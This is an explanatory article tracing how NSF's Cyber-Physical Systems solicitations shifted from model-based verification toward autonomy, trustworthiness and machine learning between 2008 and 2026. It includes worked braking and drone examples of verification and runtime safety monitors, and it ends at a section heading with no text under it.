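# The shift toward machine learning and AI in the NSF Cyber-Physical Systems solicitations

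## What is the NSF Cyber-Physical Systems program, and what did it ask for before 2015?

The Cyber-Physical Systems program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded grants since 2009 for research on cyber-physical systems (CPS). These systems, such as cars, power grids and insulin pumps, are engineered to tightly integrate computation with physical components.

Automatic emergency braking in a car shows how a cyber-physical system works. A radar or camera measures the distance to the object ahead. A computer calculates whether the car can still stop in time and applies the brakes if the margin is getting too small. As the car slows, the sensor measures the new distance, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, computing and acting a feedback loop because each action changes the next measurement.

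The distance a car needs to stop safely depends on both physics and computing. A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the sensor and computer take a tenth of a second to react, the car travels another 2 metres before it brakes, so the system must begin to react at least 27 metres from a stationary obstacle. An engineer who checks only the braking distance or only the reaction time has not shown that the car is safe.

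Formal verification, a term that matters for reading NSF's calls, is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. For the brake, the property might be that the car always stops short of the obstacle, for every speed up to some limit and every delay up to a tenth of a second. A test drive checks only one combination of speed and delay. The proof applies only under the model's assumptions. If the model assumed a dry road, the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time on a wet road that halves the braking rate, where it needs 52 metres.

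Model-based design means building and analysing a controller from explicit equations or state machines that describe the system. A state machine lists modes, such as cruising, warning and braking, and the rules for moving between them. Data-driven design derives the model or the controller from measurements instead, often by machine learning, in which a computer fits a program to examples. For the brake, engineers might record thousands of stops on dry, wet and icy roads and fit a function that predicts stopping distance. That function can capture effects that nobody knows how to write as equations, but engineers can be less sure of its predictions on a road unlike any in the recordings.

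### How a solicitation works

The National Science Foundation (NSF) awards Cyber-Physical Systems funding by competition. Each competition opens with a solicitation, a formal call for proposals that sets topics, award sizes and review criteria. From 2008 to 2014, NSF issued six solicitations for the program, all titled *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*. They can be distinguished only by their numbers, which combine a year with a sequence number: NSF 08-611, NSF 10-515, NSF 11-516, NSF 12-520, NSF 13-502 and NSF 14-542.

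Much of each solicitation is standard text about budgets and submission systems. The substantive parts are the synopsis, which states the program's goal; the revision notes, which list changes since the previous solicitation; the description of the research areas; and the review criteria. The revision notes are less reliable than a comparison of the texts. The notes for NSF 10-515 list as a change the instruction that all proposals identify the theme they address, although NSF 08-611 already contained it. The notes for NSF 14-542 omit a new list of four research topics.

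The solicitation's wording matters to applicants because their proposals are judged against it. An NSF program officer and, usually, three to ten outside experts read each proposal, and the program officer then recommends whether to fund it. Under NSF 12-520, a proposal had to address at least one of three "research target areas" and name it in both the summary and the project description. Reviewers considered how well the proposal met this requirement. NSF dropped that review criterion in the 2014 call but kept the requirement.

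The four topics in the 2014 call follow the words "including, but not limited to", so researchers could also apply with methods that were not listed. They could not point to the list for support, though, and had to argue that their work served something NSF did ask for. NSF scheduled a webinar for April 3 to help investigators understand the scope of that year's call (National Science Foundation, *Webinar*, 2014).

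### The first call and the problem it named

NSF set aside about $30 million for the first competition, with proposals due on February 27, 2009, and expected to make up to 40 awards. It was responding to a 2007 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which it cited in NSF 08-611 as support for the program. The call had three themes:

- Foundations, meaning theories, models and algorithms.
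- Methods and Tools, including programming languages and algorithms for "formally verifying properties" of combined systems.
- Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems, meaning hardware, software and the platforms on which they run.

All three reflected NSF's complaint that computer science and engineering relied on different kinds of mathematics. Computer science builds on discrete mathematics, which deals with separate steps and states and suits a program that is either braking or not braking. Engineering relies mostly on continuous mathematics, such as the calculus that describes a car slowing down. NSF argued that specialists therefore designed the computing and physical sides of a system separately, with concepts and tools that did not fit together. NSF wrote that, without a unifying theory, it was "impossible to guarantee safety and performance by design".

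Designers left wide safety margins to keep components from interfering with one another, and they relied on extensive testing, which was becoming unmanageable as systems grew. According to NSF, certification, the process of showing an authority that a system is fit for use, had come to make up more than half of total system cost. Fear of side effects held back even small software updates.

NSF had a mostly model-based remedy in mind, though it did not use that term. Under Foundations, it listed models ranging from differential equations and process algebras (formal notations for programs that run side by side) to simplified versions for analysis and others that could run inside a working system. This fits a program aimed at proving things about systems before building them.

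NSF already hoped for more autonomous systems, though it did not make autonomy a separate theme. It expected future systems to surpass those of the time in "adaptability, autonomy, efficiency, functionality, reliability, safety, and usability", and its examples included autonomous collision avoidance and autonomous systems for search and rescue. Under Foundations, it also asked for new algorithms for autonomy in networks of cyber-physical systems.

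In the slides *CPS The First Year*, Helen Gill, the computer science directorate's contact for the program, ruled out computing "merely appliquéd" onto a physical system, physical projects that treated computers as off-the-shelf parts, and proposals recycled from a single-discipline program. An applicant with a good algorithm but little or no physical system would have struggled.

### From three themes to "high confidence"

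The second call, which NSF posted in December 2009, repeated most of the first. The third, NSF 11-516, added a requirement that each project combine at least two "core issues" of CPS science, which NSF listed as control, communications, real-time resource management, cyber security, embedded software, embedded hardware, and certification and assurance. This list is the closest thing in the early calls to a statement of the expertise NSF expected on a team, and it does not include machine learning.

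NSF rewrote the call extensively for 2012. In NSF 12-520, it replaced the three themes with three target areas: the science, technology and engineering of cyber-physical systems. It also gave the program a new goal of developing the science needed to engineer complex systems "upon which people can depend with high confidence". NSF had used the phrase "high-confidence systems" in passing a year earlier. It did not define the phrase, but in context it fairly clearly means strong, evidence-based assurance that a system will behave safely and reliably. NSF tied this to verification tools, "evidence-based certification" and keeping systems certified as they change.

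The same rewrite changed how NSF presented autonomy. The first call had mainly described it as something to achieve, but NSF now also described it as a source of difficulty that had to be kept under control. NSF dropped autonomy from the headline list of qualities that future systems would have, which became "capability, adaptability, resiliency, safety, security, and usability". It also wrote that greater autonomy and cooperation demanded greater assurances of safety, security and reliability, and that engineers needed new principles for the growing number of systems that involved adaptation and autonomy. NSF 13-502 made only minor revisions and kept both the goal and the target areas.

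### The 2014 call as a baseline

NSF posted solicitation NSF 14-542 on March 5, 2014. *NSF Expands Cyber-Physical Systems Program to Include DHS, DOT* (Marzullo, 2014) presented it as the field's first interagency solicitation, since the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation had joined as sponsors. Keith Marzullo directed the NSF division responsible for computer and network systems. NSF 14-542 is a useful baseline because it was the last solicitation before autonomy and trustworthiness became separate topics.

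The wording of the high-confidence goal did not change. The three target areas were still science, technology and engineering, with light edits to their descriptions. Science covered theories that could describe computation and physics together and handle uncertainty. Technology covered tools for design, analysis and verification, and building blocks such as operating systems. Engineering covered the architecture and design of "certifiably dependable systems".

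The list of four topics was new, and NSF phrased most of it as questions:

- System design: how to make systems safe, secure and resilient in unanticipated and rapidly changing environments, and how to build in privacy.
- System verification: how to verify and certify very large systems quickly, how to certify them in increments, and how to cut down the number of situations that need testing without losing safety.
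- Real-time control and adaptation: how to control a system and adapt its behaviour as conditions change, including where network connections are poor.
- Manufacturing: how to use communication, computation and control to get from a product idea to a finished system much faster.

NSF added one further question under real-time control: "How can CPS leverage 'big data' in real-time control?" NSF 13-502 has no similar question. This is the clearest opening for data-driven design in any of the six calls, but it is narrow, covering only the use of large data sets in controlling a system. NSF did not ask how to derive a controller from data or how to verify such a controller. A second, smaller opening came from the Department of Transportation, whose office for intelligent transportation systems listed "data and information analytics" among the research challenges for connected automated vehicles.

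### "Learning" and "artificial intelligence" in the six texts

A synopsis can omit topics that appear later in the call, so the full text of each call has to be checked. Across the six documents, the word "learning" occurs ten times, always in standard NSF language about education and merit review, and "artificial intelligence" never occurs.

| Call | What a proposal had to address | "Learning" | "Artificial intelligence" |
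|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 08-611 | At least one of three themes | 2 | 0 |
| NSF 10-515 | At least one of three themes | 2 | 0 |
| NSF 11-516 | At least one of three themes, and two or more core issues | 2 | 0 |
| NSF 12-520 | At least one of three target areas | 2 | 0 |
| NSF 13-502 | At least one of three target areas | 1 | 0 |
| NSF 14-542 | At least one of three target areas | 1 | 0 |

In the first four calls, "learning" refers to education. Reviewers had to consider, for example, how well a project promoted "teaching, training, and learning". The word appears once in the 2014 call, in a passage about teaching science and mathematics. The closest phrase to "artificial intelligence" is "computational intelligence", which NSF said in the first three calls it wanted to embed in physical systems. Some researchers use that phrase for neural networks and related methods, but here it is listed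 with communication, control and sensing, and probably means little more than computing power put to good use.

The count measures what NSF asked for by name, not what it was willing to fund. NSF 08-611 already called for some systems to adapt to their surroundings and "improve performance over time", which comes close to describing machine learning without naming it. A researcher working on learning could have applied in 2014 under real-time control and adaptation, citing the big-data question in support. The proposal would still have needed to contribute to the science, technology or engineering of cyber-physical systems, and NSF's descriptions of those three areas emphasize unified models, verification and certification.

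## How did autonomy and trustworthiness become topics in the calls of 2015 to 2017?

NSF revised the solicitation every year from 2015 to 2017. It kept the three target areas, and every proposal still had to address at least one of them. Autonomy and trust entered the calls through changes to the program's goal and list of suggested research topics, and through the wishes of a new partner agency.

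### High confidence for some systems

In 2014, the National Science Foundation (NSF) wanted to engineer complex systems "upon which people can depend with high confidence". In its 2015 call, NSF 15-541, it instead wanted complex systems "which people can use or interact with and depend upon", and added: "Some of these may require high-confidence or provable behaviors." People still had to be able to depend on every system, but NSF no longer asked for the same strength of evidence in every case.

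The revision notes for 2015 list five changes, but not this one. The change was also only partial. NSF still said engineers lacked a "mature science to support systems engineering of high-confidence CPS", and under the engineering target area it still wanted designs that "will produce certifiably dependable systems". A year later, in NSF 16-549, it replaced the second phrase with "may have requirements for certifiably safe or dependable systems behavior".

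NSF gave no reason for softening the goal, but two topics it added in 2015, Smart Cities and the Internet of Things, suggest one. The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects fitted with sensors and network connections, and NSF expected there to be tens of billions of them. A parking sensor that fails is a nuisance, and few people would pay to prove its behaviour correct. Requiring high confidence of everything would have suited such devices badly. NSF still wanted them to be reliable, and asked how to get from the Internet of Things to an "Internet of Dependable and Controllable Things".

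### NASA's interest in trust

In the 2015 call, autonomy was missing from the list of topics but appeared further down, where partner agencies described research that would serve their own missions. NASA's aeronautics directorate joined the program that year with an interest in "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation". NSF did not define assured autonomy, but it apparently means autonomy backed by evidence that the system will behave safely. NASA's example was flying unmanned aircraft in the national airspace alongside other air traffic, which required research on communications, human-machine interfaces, and how an aircraft detects others and keeps a safe distance from them.

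NASA also wanted "trusted systems as a core component of all cyber physical systems". This is hard to square with the new goal in the same document, in which NSF limited high confidence to some systems, though the two agencies may have meant different things. NASA treated the meaning of trust as unsettled and listed the nature of "trust" among the things that researchers needed to study. It also wanted operational systems that could "support, monitor, and improve in real-time" the trust characteristics of a system. That implies that engineers can measure trust and that it can rise or fall while the system is running, so a certificate issued before first use would not be enough.

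### "CPS Autonomy" in 2016

NSF made autonomy a topic of its own in NSF 16-549, with proposals due between May 24 and June 7, 2016. This time the revision notes announced the change. They listed "CPS Autonomy" as a new emphasis, together with security and privacy and a widened version of Smart Cities called Smart & Connected Communities. Under the autonomy heading, the National Science Foundation asked three questions:

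- What foundational research would produce autonomous systems that function "dependably, safely, and securely" in changing and unpredictable surroundings, whether people are closely involved or hardly at all?
- How far are the resulting advances "generalizable, scalable, and 'trustworthy'"?
- What "new perspectives from other disciplines" can researchers integrate into work on autonomous cyber-physical systems?

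NSF had warned since 2012 that more autonomy required more assurance. The first question made this a topic that researchers could propose to work on.

The second question is less precise because NSF put "trustworthy" in quotation marks and did not define it. Read literally, the word describes the research advances, not the systems, so NSF may have been asking little more than whether people could rely on the results outside the laboratory. A reviewer could also have read it as a request for trustworthy machines, which would be close to NASA's concern.

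NSF's third question was open to newcomers, though NSF didn't name any. A machine learning specialist could have answered it, and so could a psychologist who studies how pilots use automation. NSF did not mention learning or data in any of the three questions. The closest it came elsewhere in the list was still the question about "big data" in real-time control, which it had carried over from 2014.

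After NSF added the new topic, teams working on autonomy no longer had to argue that NSF wanted the subject. They still had to show where they were making a new research contribution, and NSF made that requirement explicit. It added a sentence telling proposers that they should "not simply describe the development of a CPS", so a plan to build a self-driving car would not be enough by itself.

### The 2017 rewrite of verification

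"CPS Autonomy" was a topic in one competition. The National Science Foundation removed it, along with Smart & Connected Communities, in NSF 17-529, which accepted proposals in February and March 2017. In the revision notes, the foundation wrote that both were "still areas of interest to CPS" but that new solicitations also addressed them. The new solicitation for autonomy was NSF 16-608, Smart and Autonomous Systems.

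The next item in the same notes concerns verification. NSF had revised that topic "to emphasize rapid, real-time verification especially relevant in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". A comparison of the two texts bears this out:

| Part of the topic | NSF 16-549 | NSF 17-529 |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers should verify | "very large and complex CPS" | "autonomous and mixed autonomous systems with humans in or on the loop" |
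| How | Rapid verification and certification, including "incremental certification" | A mix of "real-time and design-time verification" |
| What behaviour to aim for | The trade-off between dependability and safety as design principles | "dependability or 'do no harm' behaviors" |
| Testing | A smaller "test space" for manned, unmanned and mixed authority systems | The same |

NSF dropped certification from this topic but kept "evidence-based certification" as an aim under the technology target area. It also extended the sentence in the introduction where it had asked for "verification", adding that this "may include both design-time and real-time capabilities".

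NSF did not explain "in or on the loop". In common engineering usage, a person in the loop has to act or give approval before the system goes ahead, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. For example, an operator is in the loop when approving each landing of a delivery drone, and on the loop when watching ten drones with the ability to order any of them to stop. Having a person on the loop is harder to verify because the engineer has to consider what happens if the operator notices a problem too late.

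Design-time verification happens before a system goes into use, while real-time verification happens as it runs. Engineers can combine the two, for example in a drone with two controllers. The main controller plans efficient routes but is too complicated to prove safe. The backup controller is simple and only brakes the drone to a hover. A monitor selects which controller flies the drone.

Before the first flight, engineers prove that the backup controller can always stop the drone within a known distance. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 10 metres. If a tenth of a second can pass before the backup takes over, the drone covers another metre, so the monitor must hand over control while the nearest obstacle is still at least 11 metres away. During the flight, the monitor measures that distance many times a second. The engineers do not need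 to prove anything about the main controller, provided that the monitor, its sensor and the switch all work.

The real-time part can also detect when the proof's assumptions fail. For example, if a tailwind halves the drone's braking, the drone needs 20 metres to stop, and the 11-metre threshold is no longer safe. A monitor that also measures the wind could detect this and switch at 21 metres instead.

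NSF also left the phrase "do no harm" undefined. One plausible reading is that a system must avoid causing harm, even if it fails to do its job. The same drone would meet this standard if it stopped and hovered without delivering its parcel. Proving that a system never causes harm can be much easier than proving that it always does its job.

Since the program's first call, NSF had hoped to guarantee safety "by design", but in 2017 it accepted that part of the guarantee might have to come from checks made during operation. Such checks suit autonomous systems, whose designers cannot list in advance every situation the system will meet. They would also suit a controller produced by machine learning, although NSF did not mention learning in this topic and only added it to the calls the following year.

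### What Smart and Autonomous Systems asked for

The program that took over the autonomy topic had a different character. In NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, the solicitation numbered NSF 16-608, the subject was "intelligent physical systems" that could work for long periods with little or no human help. NSF planned to spend $16.5 million on 25 to 40 awards, with a first deadline of December 19, 2016. It wanted these systems to have five qualities:

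- Cognizant: aware of their own abilities and limits, like a self-driving car that knows when conditions are unfit for self-driving.
- Taskable: able to turn a vague instruction into a plan, like a robot assistant that works out what a person wants from a few words.
- Reflective: able to monitor themselves, repair faults and learn from experience, like a network of sensors that adapts to the place where it is installed.
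- Ethical: able to follow legal and social rules, like a drone that turns off its camera when it is pointing into a private home.
- Knowledge-rich: able to reason with several kinds of knowledge, including common sense and probabilities.

In this call, NSF wrote that reflective systems "can learn from their own experiences", from other machines and people, and from instruction. None of the research topics in the three Cyber-Physical Systems calls includes this kind of learning. Proposals to this call had to concern a physical system, because NSF ruled out research relevant only to software agents, but smaller projects did not have to use a physical testbed.

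### Retreat or division of labour?

The 2017 call dropped the program's only topic with "autonomy" in the title after a single year, which on its face looks like a retreat. The word "trustworthy" also disappeared from the list of research topics, and the planned budget fell from $34 million to $31.5 million.

In February 2016, before the first proposals on "CPS Autonomy" were due, NSF had already told Congress that it wanted a separate program. In *Cyber-Enabled Materials, Manufacturing, and Smart Systems (CEMMSS)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2017 budget request, NSF said it would start a new investment in smart and autonomous systems and update the cyber-physical and robotics solicitations, "especially relating to autonomous, intelligent systems". It had held a workshop in fiscal 2015 where researchers from those two fields looked for shared problems, including some in autonomy. In a letter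 to researchers the same month as the request, Jim Kurose, then head of NSF's computing directorate, described the new program as lying "at the interstices of robotics and cyber-physical systems" (Kurose 2016, *FY17 NSF/CISE Budget Request*).

In the first Smart and Autonomous Systems call, NSF also compared the new program with related ones. It assigned design, verification and real-time control to Cyber-Physical Systems, along with the "safety, security, reliability, and trustworthiness" of such systems. It assigned self-awareness, learning and the handling of vague instructions to Smart and Autonomous Systems. David Corman, a program director for Cyber-Physical Systems, was among the contacts for both programs.

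The change mainly divided the work on autonomy between two programs. Cyber-Physical Systems kept the question of how to show that an autonomous machine is safe, and NSF moved the question of how to make such a machine more capable to the other program. The 2017 call supports this reading, since NSF rewrote the verification topic around autonomy in the same revision that removed the autonomy heading. Through a new entry from NASA's Johnson Space Center, NSF even advertised for a "tele-operated or autonomous" robot to dissect rodents on the International Space Station. The budget is also consistent with this reading, since NSF planned to spend $48 million across the two programs, compared with $34 million for Cyber-Physical Systems alone the year before.

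The change put some applicants at a disadvantage. A control engineer with a new method for autonomous flight, but no new way of verifying it, could cite a named topic in the 2016 call but not in the 2017 call. The new program suited that engineer less well because NSF's computing directorate ran it alone, whereas the engineering directorate co-sponsored Cyber-Physical Systems.

### The end of the separate program

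The split did not last. NSF issued a second *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* solicitation, NSF 18-557, in 2018, but the program was smaller. The planned budget had fallen to $12 million for 15 to 25 awards, one NSF division ran the program instead of three, and Corman was no longer a contact. The new solicitation replaced "reflective" with "adaptive" and made knowledge-rich reasoning, previously a separate theme, a requirement of all the other themes. NSF also narrowed its definition of an intelligent physical system to exclude pre-programmed factory robots, along with sensor networks that did not reconfigure or adapt themselves.

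The last deadline in that solicitation was June 1, 2020, about three and a half years after the first. There were signs before then that the program was fading. In slides from November 2019, the acting head of the computing directorate still showed the program on a chart for fiscal 2019, which had ended that September (Gianchandani, 2019, in *NSF/CISE*). But it was missing from the list of programs in NSF's artificial intelligence portfolio, which included Cyber-Physical Systems.

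NSF then created a robotics program to provide "a single home for foundational research in robotics". It announced the program on March 5, 2020, in a Dear Colleague Letter, *Announcing Creation of the Foundational Research in Robotics (Robotics) Program* (Wright, 2020), and began accepting proposals that August. Some research on smart and autonomous systems would have fitted there, since NSF defined a robot broadly as "intelligence embodied in an engineered construct". However, the letter does not mention Smart and Autonomous Systems, so it is not evidence of a formal merger.

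NSF has since archived the program page for *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* without naming a successor. It also moved the topic of connected communities out of the Cyber-Physical Systems solicitation in 2017, but the archived solicitation for *Smart and Connected Communities (S&CC)* now directs readers to NSF 25-543, which NSF lists as the latest version of Cyber-Physical Systems.

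## When did machine learning enter the calls, and what did they ask about it?

Machine learning became part of NSF's own account of the field in 2018. In the introduction to NSF 18-538, which accepted proposals in April and May of that year, the National Science Foundation wrote that concepts from artificial intelligence and machine learning were challenging "traditional ideas in CPS research". It followed this with two questions:

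- What do high confidence and verification mean for autonomous systems "that learn from their experiences"?
- How can researchers reconcile machine learning and data-driven modelling with model-based design and formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification?

Both questions concern the program's original aim of guaranteeing safety by design. NSF was now asking what that guarantee would mean for a system whose behaviour comes partly from data. The first question also joined assurance to learning. NSF had assigned learning to Smart and Autonomous Systems, but someone had to show that machines that learn are safe.

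### What applicants had to do in 2018

The two questions invited research, but projects did not have to address them. Every project did have to focus on at least one area from a new list of 13 core research areas: control, data analytics, autonomy, design, information management, the Internet of Things, mixed initiatives (systems in which people and machines share control), networking, privacy, real-time systems, safety, security and verification. Machine learning was not on the list, but a team with a method for verifying learned controllers could name verification, and a team that trained a controller from data could name control or data analytics. Autonomy, which had lost its own topic in 2017, returned as a core area.

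The National Science Foundation also listed five optional challenges. In one, "CPS and the Data Revolution", it asked what new problems would arise as the field moved from models alone to "an integrated data-driven model-based approach", and how the move would change verification. It included a version of its 2014 question about using big data in real-time control and pointed to medicine, where a system's behaviour can be uncertain and hard to observe. An insulin pump, for example, cannot measure everything that affects a patient's blood sugar, so a model fitted to that patient's data may work better than textbook equations.

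Two other requirements limited what a machine learning specialist could propose. Applicants had to explain how their project went "beyond sensing" and how the system "closes the loop", meaning the feedback loop between the computer and the physical world. A team proposing a better program for recognizing pedestrians, for example, would also have had to study what the car did with the result. Projects above $500,000 also had to test their theory on a prototype or testbed.

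NSF softened its goal again in NSF 18-538 by adding "dependable" to the list of qualities that only some systems might require, which already included high confidence and provable behaviour.

The revision notes for 2018 list seven changes, including new section headings, a shorter maximum duration for medium-sized projects and a checklist. None of the seven mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning or the core research areas. NSF did not present the list as complete, introducing it with the words "Among the changes", but a reader has to compare the full texts to see which questions are new.

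### Why the two questions are hard

The braking car can illustrate the difficulty, though the example does not come from NSF.

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car provably stops in 25 metres. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and a neural network (a program fitted to many examples) estimates the distance to the obstacle from each frame. Suppose also that the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long and the computer reacts instantly. The car travels 2 metres between frames, so the engineers make it brake as soon as the estimate falls to 30 metres, which allows 25 metres for stopping, 2 for the gap between frames and 3 for the error. If the estimate is above 30 metres, the true distance is above 27, so it will still be above 25 at the next frame and the car can stop in time.

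The proof depends on the 3-metre bound. Engineers may be able to derive such a bound for a simple radar from its physics, but they usually have no equation that gives the largest possible error of a neural network. They can prove some things about a network, such as that small changes to one particular image will not change the estimate much. Proving that the estimate is accurate for every road scene would require a mathematical definition of every road scene, which nobody has.

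The remaining option is to test the network. Suppose the engineers test it on 3,000 independent frames and the error never exceeds 3 metres. If the network fails on a fraction p of all frames, the chance of seeing no failures in the test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, and at that rate the network would fail on about 36 of them.

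The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 frames are too few to show it. The engineers would need about 108,000 clean frames to bring the bound down to one bad frame an hour, and about 1.1 billion to bring it down to one in 10,000 hours. The frames also have to be independent and typical of the roads where the car will drive. Three hours of video contain 108,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames.

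One bad frame need not cause a crash, because with 2 metres of extra margin the car could miss one frame and brake at the next. If failures were independent, a rate of 0.1% would produce two bad frames in a row only about once in 28 hours. But low sun that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The real-time checks that NSF added in 2017 help here only if the monitor has another way to measure distance, such as radar, because a monitor that relies on the same network would repeat its errors.

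Learning from experience makes this even harder. If the car updates its network every night from the day's driving, the 3,000 frames are evidence about an old version of the network. The engineers must either test again after each update or limit what an update can change.

The same car illustrates NSF's second question, about reconciling learning with models. Engineers could keep the formula for stopping distance and let the car learn its braking rate from how quickly it slows on each road. If they know that the rate is always between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, they can prove that a car that starts braking 50 metres away will stop in time. That proof holds whatever the car learns, but braking that early is too cautious on dry roads. Learning lets the car brake later when the road allows it, but then safety depends on the learned value again.

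### Machine learning becomes a core area

The 2019 call, NSF 19-553, kept the same questions and core areas. After a government shutdown delayed its work, the National Science Foundation gave applicants 60 days to respond instead of the usual 90, and justified the shorter period by describing its revisions as "minimal". The foundation added connected communities to the list of challenges, two years after removing them as a topic.

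In 2019, NSF made a larger change than "minimal" suggests by cutting its long descriptions of the science, technology and engineering of cyber-physical systems. The cut included its stated goal of enabling "evidence-based certification", which it had pursued since 2012. The revision notes do not list this cut. NSF may have only wanted a shorter document, since safety and verification remained core areas and the Department of Homeland Security still asked for certification in its own entry. But the cut removed NSF's clearest statement of what verification was for, only a year after NSF had asked how to verify learning systems.

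Machine learning joined the core areas in NSF 20-563, with the first proposals due in June 2020. The National Science Foundation made four related changes:

- It added machine learning, "including real-time learning for control", to the core areas and dropped information management.
- It encouraged new ways of combining data-driven machine learning with model-based learning for decisions and real-time control.
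- It copied its statement about AI challenging traditional ideas into the synopsis, where more readers would see it, and added that cyber-physical systems were becoming "data-rich".
- It removed the whole list of challenges, including the one on the data revolution.

In 2018 NSF asked how learning and models could be reconciled, and by 2020 it was encouraging researchers to build methods that used both. Real-time learning for control, in which the controller changes while the system runs, is the hardest case in the braking example because engineers cannot finish testing the controller before the car uses it. NSF kept its two questions about assurance in the introduction but did not require projects on machine learning to answer them.

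The wording of the new core area is slightly unclear. NSF put a dash before "including real-time learning for control" but none after it, so the phrase runs into "autonomy, design" and the rest of the list. The phrase probably applied only to control, since autonomy and design were already separate areas.

The revision notes again did not mention machine learning. Apart from standard text about NSF's proposal guide, they covered only the exclusion of small projects that year and NSF's plan to drop deadlines for small and medium-sized ones. Excluding small projects mattered to newcomers because NSF recommended that size for "emerging new and innovative ideas". In the first competition to name machine learning as a core area, the smallest possible request was $500,001, and NSF planned only 10 to 15 awards.

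| Call | Machine learning a core area? | Other wording on learning and AI | Planned budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-538 | No | Two questions about learning systems; data revolution challenge | $29.5 million |
| NSF 19-553 | No | Same as 2018 | $51.5 million |
| NSF 20-563 | Yes | Two questions kept; combined methods encouraged; challenges removed | $17 million |
| NSF 21-551 | Yes | Almost the same as 2020 | $32.4 million |
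| NSF 24-581 | Yes | Almost the same as 2020 | $30.1 million |
| NSF 25-543 | No list in the call | AI for cyber-physical systems; details on a web page | No separate figure |

### The same wording until 2024

In NSF 21-551, the National Science Foundation let researchers submit small and medium-sized projects at any time but hardly changed the text on machine learning. It copied the earlier version closely enough to repeat a spelling mistake. The 2020 sentence on combined methods had "leaning" for "learning" twice. NSF corrected one in 2021, and the other was still there in 2024.

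In 2021, NSF began excluding proposals that would improve a robot or a class of robots without contributing to cyber-physical systems more broadly, and directed them to its robotics programs. For example, a project to train a robot arm to grip fragile objects would have been out of scope, but a team could still apply to use the same arm to test a safety method that also worked for cars. NSF had opened a program for foundational robotics research the year before, which may explain the timing.

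The National Science Foundation repeated the exclusion in NSF 24-581 and kept both of its 2018 questions. Its description of the research it wanted did not mention large language models or any other recent kind of AI. The changes in this call had more to do with evidence and administration. Applicants had to detail specific experiments, including "realistic in-context experiments" that would test their hypotheses. They also had to discuss the core areas they were addressing, so just listing "machine learning" was no longer enough.

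The National Institutes of Health left the program in the same call. Its entries from 2018 to 2021 had included one of the few concrete examples of machine learning, using learned models to analyse medical data and make predictions as the data arrived. NSF now accepted only small medical proposals and sent medium-sized ones to a program on smart health and artificial intelligence.

NSF did not use the words "trustworthy" or "learning-enabled" to describe the research it wanted in any of the five calls from 2018 to 2024, or in the 2025 call. "Trustworthy" had appeared in the 2016 autonomy topic. NASA, which had asked for "trusted systems" in 2015, was no longer a partner by 2018. NSF used "learning-enabled" in the title of a separate program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In its Cyber-Physical Systems calls, it continued to write about safety, high confidence and verification, even when the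 subject was machine learning.

### The 2025 merger

The Cyber-Physical Systems program lost its separate solicitation, NSF 24-581, on July 25, 2025. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), numbered NSF 25-543, replaced it along with the call for Smart and Connected Communities, a program for research carried out with towns, cities and other communities. The new solicitation covers eleven computing programs, including Cyber-Physical Systems, and offers up to $280 million a year in total.

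The two programs now form one, with a track for foundational research and another for community-inspired research. In webinar slides, NSF (2025) explained that it had merged them to show "the maturing of the area". The merger and the wider reorganization changed several things for applicants:

- The upper limit is $1 million over as much as four years. Under NSF 24-581, the largest projects could receive $7 million.
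- Reviewers apply only NSF's two general criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society, because NSF removed the program's additional criteria.
- The Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation and Agriculture are no longer sponsors.
- Projects in the community track must respond to the needs of a clearly defined community and involve local partners in shaping the research.

The solicitation contains little about AI in cyber-physical systems. NSF wrote that it wanted advances in all areas of the field, "including artificial intelligence for cyber-physical systems", and referred applicants to the program's web page for the scope. *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research*, a notice on the website of the program's research community, CPS-VO, described the solicitation as emphasizing AI, machine learning and quantum information systems. That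 description fits the program's web page much better than the solicitation.

The page, NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, opens its list of interests for the foundational track with AI. NSF does not define the terms, but they have fairly settled meanings:

- Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. A network might recognize a pedestrian, while a written rule requires the car to brake.
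- Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a car or a robot, instead of only producing text or images.
- AI-enabled autonomy means that a system can operate with little human direction because AI makes some of its decisions.
- Safe learning keeps a system within safety limits while it learns. A car might test how well its brakes grip the road, but only when there is plenty of empty road ahead.

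NSF still lists formal verification and now explicitly extends it to systems "that integrate AI". In 2018 it asked what verification meant for systems that learn, but it now treats verifying them as an established research area. It also lists "trustworthiness", alongside security and privacy, as a way to keep systems working under attack or after a failure. The description of the community track does not mention AI.

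The list is also less binding than the old core areas. Applicants once had to focus on at least one core area, but NSF now says its interests "include, but are not limited to" the topics listed. It asks applicants to discuss their topic with a program officer well before they apply, and it may return a proposal without review if the topic does not fit. NSF only "strongly encouraged" foundational projects to test their results, a looser rule than the one it set for larger projects in 2018, so a mathematician working on safe learning might now be able to apply without building a prototype.

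This arrangement gives program officers more influence. NSF (2026) further increased it in a January letter to researchers, which announced that program officers would have more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs. The computing directorate had also reorganized into sections, including one called "Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems".

NSF 25-543 appears to have stayed in force through most of 2026. The call's entry on the federal grants website, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, still included the program after an update on May 13. In late August, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, an archive page for the older computing programs, still listed NSF 25-543 as the latest version. Two other announcements could affect the program. NSF released 12 funding notices worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research, one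 of which could eventually take over part of the program's subject. NSF also invited teams working on "AI for physical systems" to apply to X-Labs, a separate initiative.

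## Which research communities came in, and did the calls lead or follow them?

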